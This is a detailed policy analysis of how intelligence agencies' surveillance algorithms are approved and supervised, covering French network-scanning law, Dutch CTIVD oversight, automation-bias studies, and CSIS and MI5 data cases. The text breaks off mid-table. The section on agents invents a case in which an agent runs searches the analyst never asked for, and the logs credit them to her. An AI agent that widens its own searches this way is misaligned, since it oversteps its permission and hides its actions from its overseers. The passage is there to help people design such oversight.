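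Each renewal application must state how many detections the algorithm made and analyse how relevant they were, which gives the CNCTR a regular chance to notice drift. From these figures, the commission can estimate roughly what share of alerts were useful, but not how many threats the algorithm missed. Six algorithms renewed every four months would produce 18 applications a year. The commission now has seven days for each, instead of 24 hours. If it misses that deadline, its silence still counts as an opinion and the algorithm can continue.

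### From an alert to deletion

For each alert, the prime minister or a delegate must authorise the GIC to identify the people concerned and collect the related data, again after an opinion from the CNCTR. Until then, the service does not have their names.

According to Jourda, this second authorisation is mainly meant to control the number of alerts and prevent a faulty algorithm from giving a service access to a mass of data. It is a good safeguard against hurried human review. If an algorithm wrongly flagged 50,000 people, officials would have to justify identifying them before any analyst saw a name, and the CNCTR would immediately notice the unusual number of requests. The safeguard works less well when mistaken alerts are plausible and arrive steadily in small numbers, because each request would look reasonable.

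The service has 60 days from collection to use the data, which must then be destroyed. But the Code's general rules allow services to keep transcripts and extracts for as long as they are indispensable to the purpose.

Deletion protects people who were wrongly flagged, but it also removes evidence. Anyone in France can ask the CNCTR to check whether a service has put them under unlawful surveillance, and can then go to the Conseil d'État. But by the time a wrongly flagged person complains, if she ever learns of the alert, the data behind it may be gone. A review would then depend on the authorisation file and the records of how the algorithm ran.

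### What eight algorithms have produced

The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), a committee of four deputies and four senators that oversees intelligence policy, examined the technique in early 2026 and saw the parameters of some algorithms. It reported that eight algorithms had gone into service since 2017, six of which were still running. Two of the eight started in 2025, and the services expected to deploy more in 2026. The committee attributed the small number largely to the 18 months of design work and the staff it requires.

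Some algorithms had not produced the results the services hoped for, but the committee thought it too early to draw firm conclusions because the software takes time to calibrate. That explanation is fair for the algorithms launched in 2025 but less convincing for the earliest ones, which have had nine years to be calibrated.

Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026) reported in June that the government had sent senior parliamentarians its own assessment of how the technique had performed against terrorism. The public still does not know how many alerts the algorithms produced, how many were wrong, or whether any led to the discovery of a plot. Without this information, outsiders cannot judge whether the intrusion is proportionate.

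Since 2020, the services have attributed the algorithms' limited results to a lack of data, because phone metadata became less informative as people moved from ordinary phone calls to internet services. They may well be right, but the results could also be weak because the method itself is poor at finding a few dangerous people among millions. The published evidence does not show which explanation is correct. More data would help if the services are right, but would mainly increase the intrusion if the method is at fault.

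The delegation's report and the Senate committee's opinion both support the technique, but they are not independent. Muriel Jourda chaired the delegation and wrote the opinion, which draws on the delegation's findings.

### How the permitted uses grew

Parliament introduced the technique in 2015 as an experiment against terrorism, and the Constitutional Council upheld it that year. A 2021 law made it permanent and allowed the algorithms to use full web addresses (URLs), but did not extend it beyond terrorism. In 2024 Parliament temporarily added two purposes, protecting national defence and detecting foreign interference.

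| From | Permitted purposes | Full web addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Terrorism, as an experiment | No |
| 2021 | Terrorism, permanently | Yes |
| 2024 | Also national defence and foreign interference, until July 2028 | Yes |
| June 2025 | The same | No |
| August 2026 | Also serious organised crime; everything except terrorism ends in July 2029 | Yes, in three categories |
| July 2029 | Terrorism only, unless Parliament extends the others | Yes, in three categories |

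Full web addresses are controversial because they reveal more than ordinary metadata. They can show which article someone opened or, on some search engines, the words they typed. French regulators therefore call them "mixed" data, part metadata and part content.

The delegation considers it technically unfeasible to split each address and scan only the harmless part. The services add that opponents would exploit the gap this left. It is unclear how many full addresses the algorithms could read in practice, because most web traffic is now encrypted and an operator can normally see a site's name but not a page's full address.

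### The Constitutional Council's decision of June 2025

In 2025 Parliament passed a law against drug trafficking whose Article 15 would have extended the use of network-scanning algorithms to organised crime. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group, told the Constitutional Council that Article 15 and several other provisions were unconstitutional. It also argued that many of the law's surveillance measures went far beyond drug trafficking.

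The Council struck down Article 15 on 12 June 2025. When a new law amends an older one, the Council can also examine the older provisions. It reviewed the 2021 rules on web addresses for the first time and struck them down too, so the services lost a power they already had as well as the one they were asking for.

As Jourda sets out, the Council's reasoning had three steps:

1. The algorithms could systematically analyse data on a large scale, and the web addresses in that data might reveal the content of messages or what people had read.
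2. The law allowed this for all data crossing operators' networks, without any condition on what kind of information the addresses revealed.
3. Parliament had therefore failed to strike a fair balance between preventing crime and protecting private life.

According to the Council's official commentary, the legislature must itself define more precisely which data the algorithms may use, and cannot rely on the CNCTR to check each algorithm and stop excessive ones. The commentary also makes clear that the Council did not intend to ban algorithms permanently, even ones that process web addresses.

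The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion about Britain, finding that good inspectors did not make up for weak authorisation. The French decision adds a reason that concerns democracy as much as privacy. The CNCTR examines algorithms in secret, and its view of what is acceptable can change as its members change, whereas a limit written into a statute is public and Parliament has to vote openly to loosen it.

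### The 2026 law

The government responded on 8 April 2026 with Article 18 of a bill updating France's military spending plans. The article rewrote all of L. 851-3, restored the use of web addresses and again added organised crime. The deputies adopted the final text, the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026), on 1 July. The president signed it into law on 16 August, and Article 18 became Article 32 of the law.

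An algorithm may now use a full web address only if this is strictly necessary and the address falls into at least one of three categories:

- It leads to material whose subject is connected with a relevant threat, such as a page on a terrorist group's website.
- It leads to a resource that there is serious reason to think people are using for such a threat. Jourda's example is a search request containing revealing keywords.
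- It has technical features that may reveal a threat, such as the traces of a known method of cyberattack.

The third category is fairly narrow, since it concerns the form of an address more than what a person is reading. The first is much broader. Its wording does not clearly exclude a newspaper report about a bombing or a historian's archive of propaganda, since both are connected with terrorism. The CNCTR would presumably object to an algorithm that flagged everyone who read such material, but the protection would then depend on the CNCTR again, and the Council had already criticised that dependence. Jourda nevertheless thought the categories met the Council's demands, and the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement called the balance satisfactory.

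The organised crime provision covers trafficking in drugs, weapons and explosives, and related smuggling, money laundering and handling of the proceeds. For lesser offences, it applies only where the maximum sentence is ten years. The wording is almost the same as in the 2025 law. Keeping it is defensible because, according to the commentary, the Council objected mainly that the law did not specify the data, and the new categories are meant to correct this.

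Jourda observes that most of the new safeguards codify existing practice or repeat principles found elsewhere in the Code. She attributes this to the government's wish to show as many guarantees as possible to a Council whose rulings it finds hard to predict. The most important improvements seem to be the CNCTR's access to the scanned data, the longer deadlines, and the rule that a first authorisation cannot take effect without either the CNCTR's opinion or a court ruling.

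The Constitutional Council ruled on the law on 6 August 2026, after more than 60 left-wing and Green deputies challenged it. Informations ouvrières' *Loi de programmation militaire* (2026), an article in a left-wing newspaper hostile to the law, reports that the deputies invoked the right to privacy and that the Council upheld all the contested provisions without reservations. Social Mag's *LPM* says the deputies contested six articles and that the Council approved wider powers of digital surveillance.

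The rules became law after the Council had reviewed the statute, but neither account names the article on algorithms, so it is not established that the Council specifically approved the three categories of web address. This matters because, in France, a person involved in a court case can normally challenge a law already in force only if the Council has not yet declared that particular provision constitutional. If the Council did not rule on Article 32 itself, a later challenge remains possible.

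### When a change needs new approval

Parliament also argued about what should happen when engineers alter a running algorithm. In practice, the CNCTR and the services distinguish three levels of change:

- For a minor change, such as an updated list of phone numbers, it is enough to inform the commission.
- A larger change requires the commission's opinion and a new authorisation from the prime minister, which can take the form of a renewal.
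- A change that in effect creates a new algorithm, such as a new purpose or the first use of web addresses, goes through the full procedure for a first application.

The Assemblée nationale wanted to put part of this into the law. Under its version, an application to renew an algorithm with significantly changed parameters would have followed the longer procedure for new algorithms. The Senate committee removed the provision on the recommendation of Jourda, who argued that the existing practice caused no difficulty and that a strict rule could be harmful. If attackers changed the web addresses they used, for example, the GIC might have to wait 45 days before it could look for the new ones. The provision does not appear in the final law.

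Her example is a good reason to exempt routine updates, but the Assemblée's text already applied only to significant changes. Parliament left the CNCTR to distinguish between the two in practice. This is probably lawful, because the Council's 2025 decision concerned the choice of data, not later changes. But a future commission could accept much larger changes without an amendment to the statute.

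The requirement to report every change would also make it hard to use software that continually rewrites its own criteria, although the law does not say so, because the authorisation must set out the design parameters and the CNCTR must be told of each modification. The delegation found that the algorithms it examined followed specific criteria set by people, and it rejected the popular description of them as a "black box". The law does not expressly rule out a trained neural network, but one whose parameters nobody could explain would be difficult to describe in an authorisation.

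### Is it mass surveillance?

The deputies who had challenged the 2025 law argued in an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale that the technique automates the mass collection of connection data. The CNCTR denies that it is mass surveillance. In its report for 2024, which Jourda quotes, the commission argues that the services do not learn what large numbers of identified or identifiable people are doing. The delegation agrees, and adds that the GIC does not build a lasting database on the whole population.

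The critics count everyone whose data the software scans, possibly millions of people, while the CNCTR counts only those about whom an intelligence service learns something, who are few if the safeguards work. Both descriptions can be accurate. But because European courts treat the scan itself as an interference, the government has to justify scanning the larger group. The second authorisation and the rapid deletion make that easier to justify, but they do not reduce the number of people scanned.

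The extension to organised crime is the most doubtful. A speaker in the Assemblée nationale's law committee defended it by arguing that drug trafficking threatens the rule of law and that wealthy criminal groups constantly adapt to police methods. There is also a statistical argument for it. Traffickers outnumber terrorists, so an algorithm with the same error rates would produce a larger share of correct alerts.

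But the EU Court of Justice allowed this kind of scanning only when there is a serious threat to national security. In a 2022 case about Irish phone records, it refused to treat even particularly serious crime as such a threat. The French government would need to show that trafficking on its present scale endangers the state and not only public safety. It may be able to do so for some trafficking networks, but the law also covers much less serious trafficking offences.

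Parliament set a time limit on the experiment, and the government must report on the newer purposes by 1 January 2029, six months before they expire. *Amendement n° CL25* (Iordanoff, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2026) proposed giving the delegation a version of the report with examples of how the algorithms were used. The final law requires a version that presents the algorithms themselves.

The timetable may be too short to usefully assess algorithms for detecting organised crime. If engineers began designing one when the law took effect and needed the usual 18 months, it would start running in early 2028 and have less than a year of results by the time of the report. Parliament would then have to decide on an extension with little more evidence than it has now.

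The CNCTR's president told Jourda that the commission already considers itself at the limit of its capacity and that more algorithms would make this worse. The 2026 law gives the commission more time and more access, but neither will help much if it has too few staff to examine what it can now access.

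## Supervision while an algorithm is in use

Supervision continues for as long as the algorithm is in use, whereas prior approval ends with a decision on one application. Queries, alerts and software changes keep arriving, and a body with few staff, such as France's CNCTR, can examine only a small part of them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops individual results, as when an analyst rejects an alert. In systemic oversight, engineers look at many results together and retrain or redesign the tool. In compliance oversight, officials enforce the legal rules. Overseers must understand the system well enough to notice a fault and have enough control to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight is an illusion without that control. An outside oversight body mostly does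 compliance work, but it depends on the records that analysts and engineers leave.

### What a supervisor can watch

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Each query or model run, with user, time, data and result | A history of who did what | Entries may lack the reason or the permission behind a query |
| Sample of queries | Log entries drawn at random, with analysts' reasons | An estimate of how often queries break the rules | Rare abuse seldom turns up |
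| Sample of alerts | Alerts and what investigators later found | The share of alerts that were right | Outcomes are often unknown, and missed targets stay hidden |
| Drift monitoring | Current data and scores, and those from the time of approval | A warning that something has changed | A few people changing their behaviour leave no visible trace |
| Notices of model changes | The new version, the reason and fresh test results | A decision on whether the tool needs new approval | The agency decides what counts as a change |
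| Direct access | An inspector's own account on agency systems | Checks that the agency did not select or prepare | Inspectors must know which systems exist |

Random samples are better at finding common faults than rare ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose analysts run 200,000 queries a month. If one query in 100 is improper, an inspector who reads 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 20 queries that month are improper, perhaps because one officer keeps looking up his former wife, her chance is 3 per cent. To catch him, she has to search the log for patterns, such as repeated queries about a person unconnected with his cases.

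The supervisor can track the precision of alerts, which is the share that are correct. The first tool in the earlier table had a precision of 3.5 per cent. If the agency fully investigates 1,000 of the tool's alerts a month, about 35 should be correct, though the number will usually vary between 23 and 47 by chance. A month with 17 correct alerts is therefore a clear warning, but a month with 30 is not yet evidence of a decline.

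Missed targets are much harder to count. The same tool missed 200 targets among the almost 50 million people it did not flag. Investigating 10,000 of those people at random would seriously invade their privacy and probably not find a single target. A more practical method is to plant invented targets in the data every month, as testers can do before approval, and count how many the tool catches.

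Monitoring software can detect some drift without knowing who the real targets are, because it only compares today's data and scores with earlier ones. For example, it would detect a change in an airline's booking format. It is weakest against deliberate evasion. If 20 couriers changed their phone habits, the software would miss it because 20 people barely affect the statistics of 50 million.

The Dutch services have accepted that even fairly simple software needs a check on changing data. Their independent supervisory committee, the CTIVD, examined the filters they apply to bulk interception. It found some carelessness but nothing unlawful, according to *Beslisnota beleidsreactie op CTIVD-rapport nr. 85 over de toepassing van het filterkader* (2026), an internal note from the AIVD, the civilian intelligence service. The committee recommended a procedure that takes account of changes in the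 data streams, and the services agreed to write one.

Notices of model changes have a similar weakness to logs because the agency writes them. French law requires the government to tell the CNCTR about every change to a network-scanning algorithm. Engineers will report a new model, but they may not think to report that somebody lowered the alert threshold for a week during an emergency, even though that could flag thousands more people.

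Direct access makes a supervisor less dependent on what the agency chooses to report. According to the CTIVD's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the committee can directly access all relevant systems of the AIVD and its military counterpart, the MIVD. Staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary, and it can hire outside experts. At least twice a year, it samples the services' systems to check how they decide whether to keep a newly discovered software vulnerability secret. It also meets the two services' chief information officers every quarter.

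### Tools for data-driven oversight

Inspectors with this kind of access still can't read everything, so they need software of their own. Vieth and Wetzling (2019), in *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight*, proposed seven tools, some of which they borrowed from financial supervision and IT security:

- Data minimisation verification: inspectors search an agency's databases for items that its filters should have removed, such as the phone numbers of people with special legal protection.
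- Hidden pattern detector: software looks through query logs for suspicious use.
- Data-sharing alerts: the system notifies inspectors automatically of important arrangements to share data with foreign services.
- Deletion monitor: inspectors look for anomalies in the statistics of what the agency has deleted, because merged databases can keep records past their legal limit.
- Authorisation tracker: a digital record of all warrants lets judges notice boilerplate justifications, or several surveillance measures running at the same time.
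- Risk assessment: inspectors score each of the agency's systems and spend their time on the riskiest.
- Oversight-carrier dialogues: inspectors talk regularly to telecommunications companies, who can report errors such as a wrongly installed tap.

These would help, but they were designed mainly to check how agencies handle data. Only the first tests whether software is accurate, and that software is a filter. None would reveal that a target discovery model had become less accurate. An oversight body would have to add the alert samples and planted targets described above to detect that.

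Oversight bodies have adopted some of the tools on the list. Vieth and Wetzling reported in 2019 that some pioneers already used some of them, that a minority of European bodies had direct access to agency systems, and that the CTIVD had started a project called "Oversight 3.0" on deletion and new methods. Dutch services must now notify the CTIVD before they send certain intercepted data abroad, and ministers must report when they destroy a bulk dataset because its term has run out. These notices partly serve the purpose of data-sharing alerts and a deletion monitor, but people send them, so an omission could go unnoticed. In Sweden, the Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate itself gives the signals agency access to only the cables that the court's permit covers, which is a stronger control than a dialogue with carriers. There is little public evidence that any oversight body runs automatic pattern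 detection across an agency's complete logs.

A lack of money is part of the reason. Vieth and Wetzling suspected that most European countries spent less than 1 per cent as much on expanding oversight as on intelligence. Germany's federal intelligence budget was about €1.4 billion in 2018, while the secretariat of its parliamentary oversight committee and G10 Commission received €3 million. Vieth and Wetzling acknowledge that this comparison is rough, because other German bodies also do oversight work.

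### The Dutch move from approval to supervision

The Netherlands has moved some checks from before an operation to during it. A temporary act, in force since 1 July 2024, covers investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes and changes the rules on bulk datasets. For operations under the act, the TIB (the Dutch approval board) no longer reviews every step in advance. The head of a service can permit the initial exploration of a computer system, and the services can add a target's new phone or account to an existing operation without going back to the TIB. The CTIVD now supervises the technical risks of hacking.

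In exchange, the CTIVD can issue binding rulings in these areas. If it finds something unlawful, it can order the service to stop using the power, destroy the data, or both. The minister can appeal against these rulings, just as with the TIB's. The committee's decision is also binding when a minister wants to keep certain bulk datasets beyond the normal 18 months, an extension that ministers have to renew every year.

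In a letter to parliament, the CTIVD (2025) explains that the change was made because the services work in an increasingly dynamic field and need more flexibility. This is a good argument in the case of hacking. If a foreign hacking group moves to a new server overnight, a service that waits several days for approval may lose track of the group.

The main objection to supervision during use is that a supervisor can stop an operation only after it has started. Bert Hubert, then the TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 because the planned law would remove much of the technical assessment he had been appointed to make. His objection applies strongly to hacking, where a mistake can damage a system before anyone intervenes. It applies somewhat less to an algorithm that ranks stored records, if the supervisor stops it before anyone acts on its results.

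A more practical problem was that the CTIVD was not ready. The government had promised it ten extra posts in 2022, but the CTIVD had nowhere secure to put the new staff until April 2025. Full binding supervision began only on 1 October 2025, 15 months after the law took effect. According to a ministers' letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the TIB would assess applications under the act only if the CTIVD could supervise what followed. The services therefore had to wait for some of their new flexibility.

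There is still little evidence about how well the new arrangement works. The TIB says in its annual report for 2025 that the services used the act in only 1.5 per cent of their applications that year. Members of the GroenLinks-PvdA group concluded in parliamentary questions that the first official evaluation fell short (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

By December 2025 the CTIVD had not used its power to stop an operation. It told parliament that milder interventions had worked, partly because the services knew it could issue a binding ruling. That may well be true, but the committee also said that it weighs the impact of a binding ruling carefully and regards one as a last resort, so the power could also have gone unused because the committee was too cautious. Data on how often a service changed or ended an operation after a milder intervention would help to show which explanation is right.

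Article 8, the part of the act that matters most for algorithms, had not come into use. It would put the automated analysis of metadata from bulk interception under the CTIVD's binding supervision. The services held off using it because they, the TIB and the CTIVD disagreed about which analyses the underlying provision of the 2017 law covers. The ministers' letter of 19 December 2025, published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, mentions the same exception. The Dutch experience therefore provides some evidence about supervising hacking, but almost none yet about whether supervision during use can replace prior approval of target discovery.

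The CTIVD expects the coming revision of the 2017 law to extend the shift, and it wants to keep its binding powers. The coalition agreement of January 2026 would also merge approval and supervision in a single body, which both the TIB and the CTIVD prefer.

### What the CTIVD found in the systems

In June 2026 the CTIVD completed an investigation of how the AIVD and MIVD handle bulk datasets after acquiring them, excluding data from bulk interception. Its report, *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), describes what happened when a supervisor tried to rely on audit logs.

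The logs recorded who had retrieved which data, which was enough to investigate a leak but not to detect unauthorised use. Because permissions had changed and staff had moved between departments, the CTIVD often could not establish whether someone had been entitled to see the data on the day they searched it. It also could not easily tell whether they had only looked the data up or had also used it.

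In several cases, staff had access to restricted datasets without authorisation or after their authorisation had ended, which the committee found unlawful. To their credit, the services had discovered and reported most of the cases themselves. In their reply to parliament, published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), they promised better logging and software that lets staff search a dataset only while they have permission. The software is probably more valuable, because it would prevent unauthorised searches rather than record them.

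The CTIVD also examined the use of a few datasets in detail and found no irregularities and no sign of improper algorithms. This is reassuring but limited, because analysts used those datasets to look up particular people or numbers, not to search for unknown suspects, and the committee relied partly on logs whose limits it had described.

Some departments had used bulk datasets for supporting work, which can include improving models, without applying the rules on access and retention. The services argued that this was not direct intelligence use, but the committee found no legal basis for the distinction. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, said the services appeared to be training their own AI on citizens' data, according to Security.NL's *Bits of Freedom*. The report makes that claim plausible but does not establish it.

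The CTIVD recommended better data lineage to show how useful each dataset is. Data lineage is a record that traces a fact in an intelligence report back to the data behind it. A supervisor of algorithms could also use this record to trace a mistaken report back to the model and data that produced it.

In September 2025, while the bulk dataset investigation was still under way, the committee announced an exploratory study of AI, and it published the findings a year later. The CTIVD's *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026) reports that both services are adopting AI and automated data analysis faster than they are putting rules, safeguards and staff training in place. There is no central direction or central overview of the systems. The committee had warned in 2020 that the services were not turning law and policy into working practice, and it found that they still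 had not done so sufficiently.

According to Nieuws.nl's *CTIVD*, an agency report on the findings, rules differ between departments and some employees do not know which systems use AI. Much therefore depends on the people who manage the systems, whom the CTIVD considered capable, though it saw the dependence on them as a weakness. An analyst who does not know that a list comes from a model has no reason to question its ranking. The broadcaster NOS, quoted in Joop's opinion article *Inlichtingendiensten AIVD en MIVD gebruiken ongecontroleerde AI*, noted that the lack of an overview also hampers the supervisor.

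The study aimed to map AI use and its risks so that the committee could decide whether to investigate its lawfulness. It therefore provides evidence of weak management but does not establish that particular algorithms broke the law. The next step is to discuss how and by when the services will report their progress to the committee.

The CTIVD's mandate also leaves open who should check a model's error rate. The CTIVD supervises whether the services act lawfully, while parliament, the Netherlands Court of Audit and others examine whether they are effective, and the error rate is relevant to both. Dutch law requires careful data processing, which the CTIVD interprets as including accurate and current data, so it has good grounds to ask for error rates. If it left them to the auditors as a matter of effectiveness, perhaps nobody would check them regularly.

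### Do analysts correct the algorithm?

Every arrangement described so far assumes that an analyst will catch many of the tool's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, policies and official guides that relied on this assumption. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, others stressed the official's freedom to disagree with the tool, and the strictest required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded from earlier research that people could not reliably do what any of these policies expected. He argued that the policies made matters worse, because having a human involved made faulty tools look acceptable, and that person took the blame when the tools failed.

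He proposed that before using a particular tool, an agency show evidence that people can oversee it and then obtain public approval. A secret service could not publish all of the evidence, but it could give it to an oversight body.

Later research supports much of Green's criticism, but its findings are more mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but people tended to worsen the results when the AI was better. An analyst is therefore most useful as a check when she has information the software lacks, such as what a source said last week.

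Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training helps. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had received AI training, six written cases and advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73 per cent on average, and the others scored 85 per cent. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the wrong advice lowered scores on those cases by an average of more than 20 points. The trial was small, but it suggests that a training course should not be treated as a safeguard.

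The design of the task also affects how many of an algorithm's errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they found accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to point them out. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while paying for accuracy had no consistent effect. Accepting and rejecting an alert should take about the same effort, because an intelligence analyst who can accept one with a click but must write a paragraph to reject it will probably accept too many.

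Most of these experiments test whether people trust a tool too much. In target discovery, trusting it too little may be just as serious, because almost every alert is wrong and an analyst soon gets used to dismissing them. In a similar study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), volunteers searching simulated baggage images missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. An analyst reading files has more time and information than someone scanning a bag, so the figures do not transfer directly, but the rarity of targets pushes both towards missing them.

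A supervisor can't detect either habit from the rejection rate alone. At a precision of 3.5 per cent, an analyst who rejected every alert without reading it would be right more than 96 times in 100. Airports deal with this by projecting images of fictional weapons onto real bags and recording whether screeners notice. An agency could likewise mix invented alerts into the queue, some describing a convincing target and others an innocent person, and remove them before anyone acts on them. The supervisor would then have a measured error rate for the human check as well as for the software.

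### Comparing work with and without the tool

To learn whether analysts do better with a tool than without it, an agency needs more than accurate figures about alerts. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) proposed prospective benchmarking, in which an agency sets aside a random share of its new cases for officials to decide without the algorithm. Because the cases are chosen at random, a lasting difference in results probably comes from the tool. The comparison continues for as long as the tool is in use, so it can reveal drift and whether officials have begun to defer to the software.

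The method would suit triage quite well. Suppose software ranks incoming reports and the agency has analysts read one report in 20 without the ranking. If they recognise 80 per cent of the important reports unaided and 85 per cent with the software, the unaided group must contain about 520 important reports before the agency can reliably detect the difference. If one report in 100 is important, analysts would have to read about 52,000 reports without the software, out of a total of just over a million. A large signals intelligence agency could eventually manage this, although it would also need to have a sample carefully reread to determine which reports were important.

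Target discovery is much harder. Nobody can search 50 million people by hand, so the unaided group would have to be conventional leads from informants or foreign partners, which concern different people. Confirmed targets are also too few for a quick comparison. And few agency heads would turn off a trusted tool for a random group of people if one of them might be planning an attack.

Delaying the score would meet part of this last objection. For a random share of non-urgent alerts, the analyst could receive the underlying file without the score, mixed with files the tool did not flag. She would record her judgment, and the system would reveal the score a day later. The agency would lose little time and learn whether the score had improved her decision. But officials would have to look at some people only for the comparison, so the test would need a legal basis and a strict limit on the number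 of files.

Long use of a tool can also weaken people's performance without it, which is the baseline for judging the tool's value. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,443 examinations done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found adenomas, a type of growth, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the decline. If analysts lose skills in a similar way, a tool could seem more valuable each year simply because its users had become worse at working without it. An agency should therefore record how well analysts perform before it introduces the tool.

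### Language models and agents

Error rates and benchmarks are easiest to track when a tool does one job. A language model can be used for tasks as different as translating letters and picking out suspects, and its average accuracy across them would be meaningless. The log therefore has to record what each request was for, and the supervisor has to sample each kind of task separately, giving the most attention to requests that single out people.

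The number of prompts is also a problem. If an agency's 1,000 analysts each send 40 prompts a day for 220 days a year, they send 8.8 million a year. At one minute per prompt, reading them all would occupy about 90 inspectors full time. Software could pick out suspicious prompts, but, as in target discovery, most of its warnings would be wrong if the cases it was looking for were rare. If 880 prompts were improper, a detector that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would produce about 800 correct warnings and 88,000 wrong ones. Inspectors would do better to start with the few prompts that reach sensitive datasets or ask for a ranking of people, which the system can identify from its own access records.

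To notice when a supplier has updated a model, an agency can keep, for example, 500 old tasks with known answers and run them every night. If the model usually gets 90 per cent right, a fall of four points would probably not be due to chance. The log should also record exactly which version of the model produced each answer, because an inspector who tries to reproduce a mistake on a newer version may not be able to.

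Agents are harder to supervise because they carry out a series of steps without further instruction. Gaube and colleagues point out that greater autonomy can produce new kinds of failure, and that several systems may depend on one another. Suppose an analyst asks an agent who controls a shipping company, and the agent decides to search passenger records for the directors' travelling companions. A conventional log would attribute those searches to the analyst, who did not choose them and may not know about them. To avoid this, the log would need to record her instruction, each step the agent took, and the permission for that step.

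An agent can also finish thousands of searches before an inspector opens the log. The inspector can still investigate afterwards, but stopping the agent in time requires automatic limits, such as a cap on the number of people it may search for or a block on datasets outside the case. Somebody has to set those limits before the agent starts. The case for flexibility that moved Dutch checks from approval to supervision is therefore weaker for agents, because the supervisor may have no time to intervene.

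## Review, remedy and responsibility after the event

If nobody stops a mistake while an algorithm is running, four kinds of review remain afterwards. In an invented example, a model flags a man because his phone is often near a suspect's. An analyst reports that the man is likely to be a courier, and the immigration ministry refuses him a residence permit.

| Kind of review | Who carries it out | Question about the courier report |
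|---|---|---|
| Inspection of legality | An oversight body | Could the agency lawfully hold the location data and run the model on it? |
| Evaluation of analytic quality | Reviewers who did not write the report, usually officials | Did the evidence justify the word "likely"? |
| Investigation of an incident | The agency, an inspector or a public inquiry | Why did the model mistake neighbours for associates, and who else did it flag for that reason? |
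| Complaint | A court, tribunal or complaints body | Did the agency wrong this man, and what must it do for him? |

An agency may follow every rule and still wrongly identify a man as a courier. It may also correctly identify a courier using data it should have destroyed. An inspector who examines only legality would find no fault with the report in the first case, even though it harmed an innocent man.

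### Ten years of unlawful data in Canada

CSIS, Canada's domestic intelligence service, opened its Operational Data Analysis Centre in April 2006 to get more out of data its investigations had already produced. When CSIS intercepts a target's communications under a warrant, it also picks up those of people unconnected to the threat. Its warrants required it to review this material and destroy whatever was irrelevant. CSIS destroyed the content of the irrelevant communications but kept their metadata indefinitely. The centre's software searched this metadata for links that no human could have found.

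In October 2016 the Federal Court (2016) ruled that keeping this metadata was illegal. CSIS may collect information only "to the extent that it is strictly necessary", and the judge, Simon Noël, held that the same limit applies to keeping it.

A later review brought the practice to light. The Security Intelligence Review Committee (SIRC), which then reviewed CSIS's work, studied the agency's use of metadata and concluded that CSIS should have been more explicit with the court. Noël read the committee's annual report in January 2016 and understood for the first time that CSIS was keeping outsiders' data indefinitely. The next day he ordered CSIS to explain itself under oath.

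Prior approval by judges was the check that had failed. CSIS had told the responsible minister about the programme, and its records from 2006 to 2008 show that it meant to tell the court as well. After that the plan disappears from the records, and nobody could explain why. In December 2011, in the last minutes of a hearing on other matters, a CSIS lawyer presented "minor changes" to the wording of warrants. Under the new wording, CSIS would have to destroy only the content of irrelevant communications. The lawyer mentioned that CSIS kept the metadata, but not that it had a centre for analysing it. In 2015 Noël asked about outsiders' information over six hearings, and CSIS's lawyers requested more time without mentioning the programme.

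According to a chronology by meadowlakeNOW, CSIS named the centre in its public report for 2007–08 and said that it analysed data "collected on subjects of investigation". That description omitted the problematic data, which was about people who were not subjects of investigation.

Noël found that CSIS had breached its duty of candour, the obligation to give a court all the relevant facts when no opponent is present, but the evidence did not establish that the breach was deliberate. Coulombe (2016) announced in *CSIS Director statement regarding decision of the Federal Court* that the service had halted all access to the data and all analysis of it. Goodale (2016) said in *Statement by Public Safety Minister Ralph Goodale on the ruling* that the government would not appeal. In December CSIS told a parliamentary committee that SIRC would review the service's response and report to the minister,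 according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Parliament later passed the dataset rules under which the Intelligence Commissioner now works.

The judge considered ordering CSIS to destroy the data but decided against it, because he was unsure of his jurisdiction and had heard no argument on the point. He also declined to limit analysis, writing that the law places no limit on how far CSIS may analyse information about a threat once it lawfully holds that information. The ruling therefore restricted only the data that went into the software. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later took the opposite view of police data. The Canadian court received evidence that the centre had produced some useful leads, but it did not examine how often the centre had been wrong.

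### MI5's unlawful holding of data

The British case concerned a computer environment in which MI5 stored and analysed data obtained under warrants. The law required MI5 to destroy each copy of the data once it no longer had grounds to keep it. MI5 had published a deletion policy for its staff in 2013 but did not apply it to much of the data. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *(1) Liberty, (2) Privacy International* (2023), the serious failings lasted from late 2014 to April 2019. The campaign groups that brought the case had argued that the failings began by 2012 at the latest.

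| Date | Inside MI5 | Outside MI5 |
|---|---|---|
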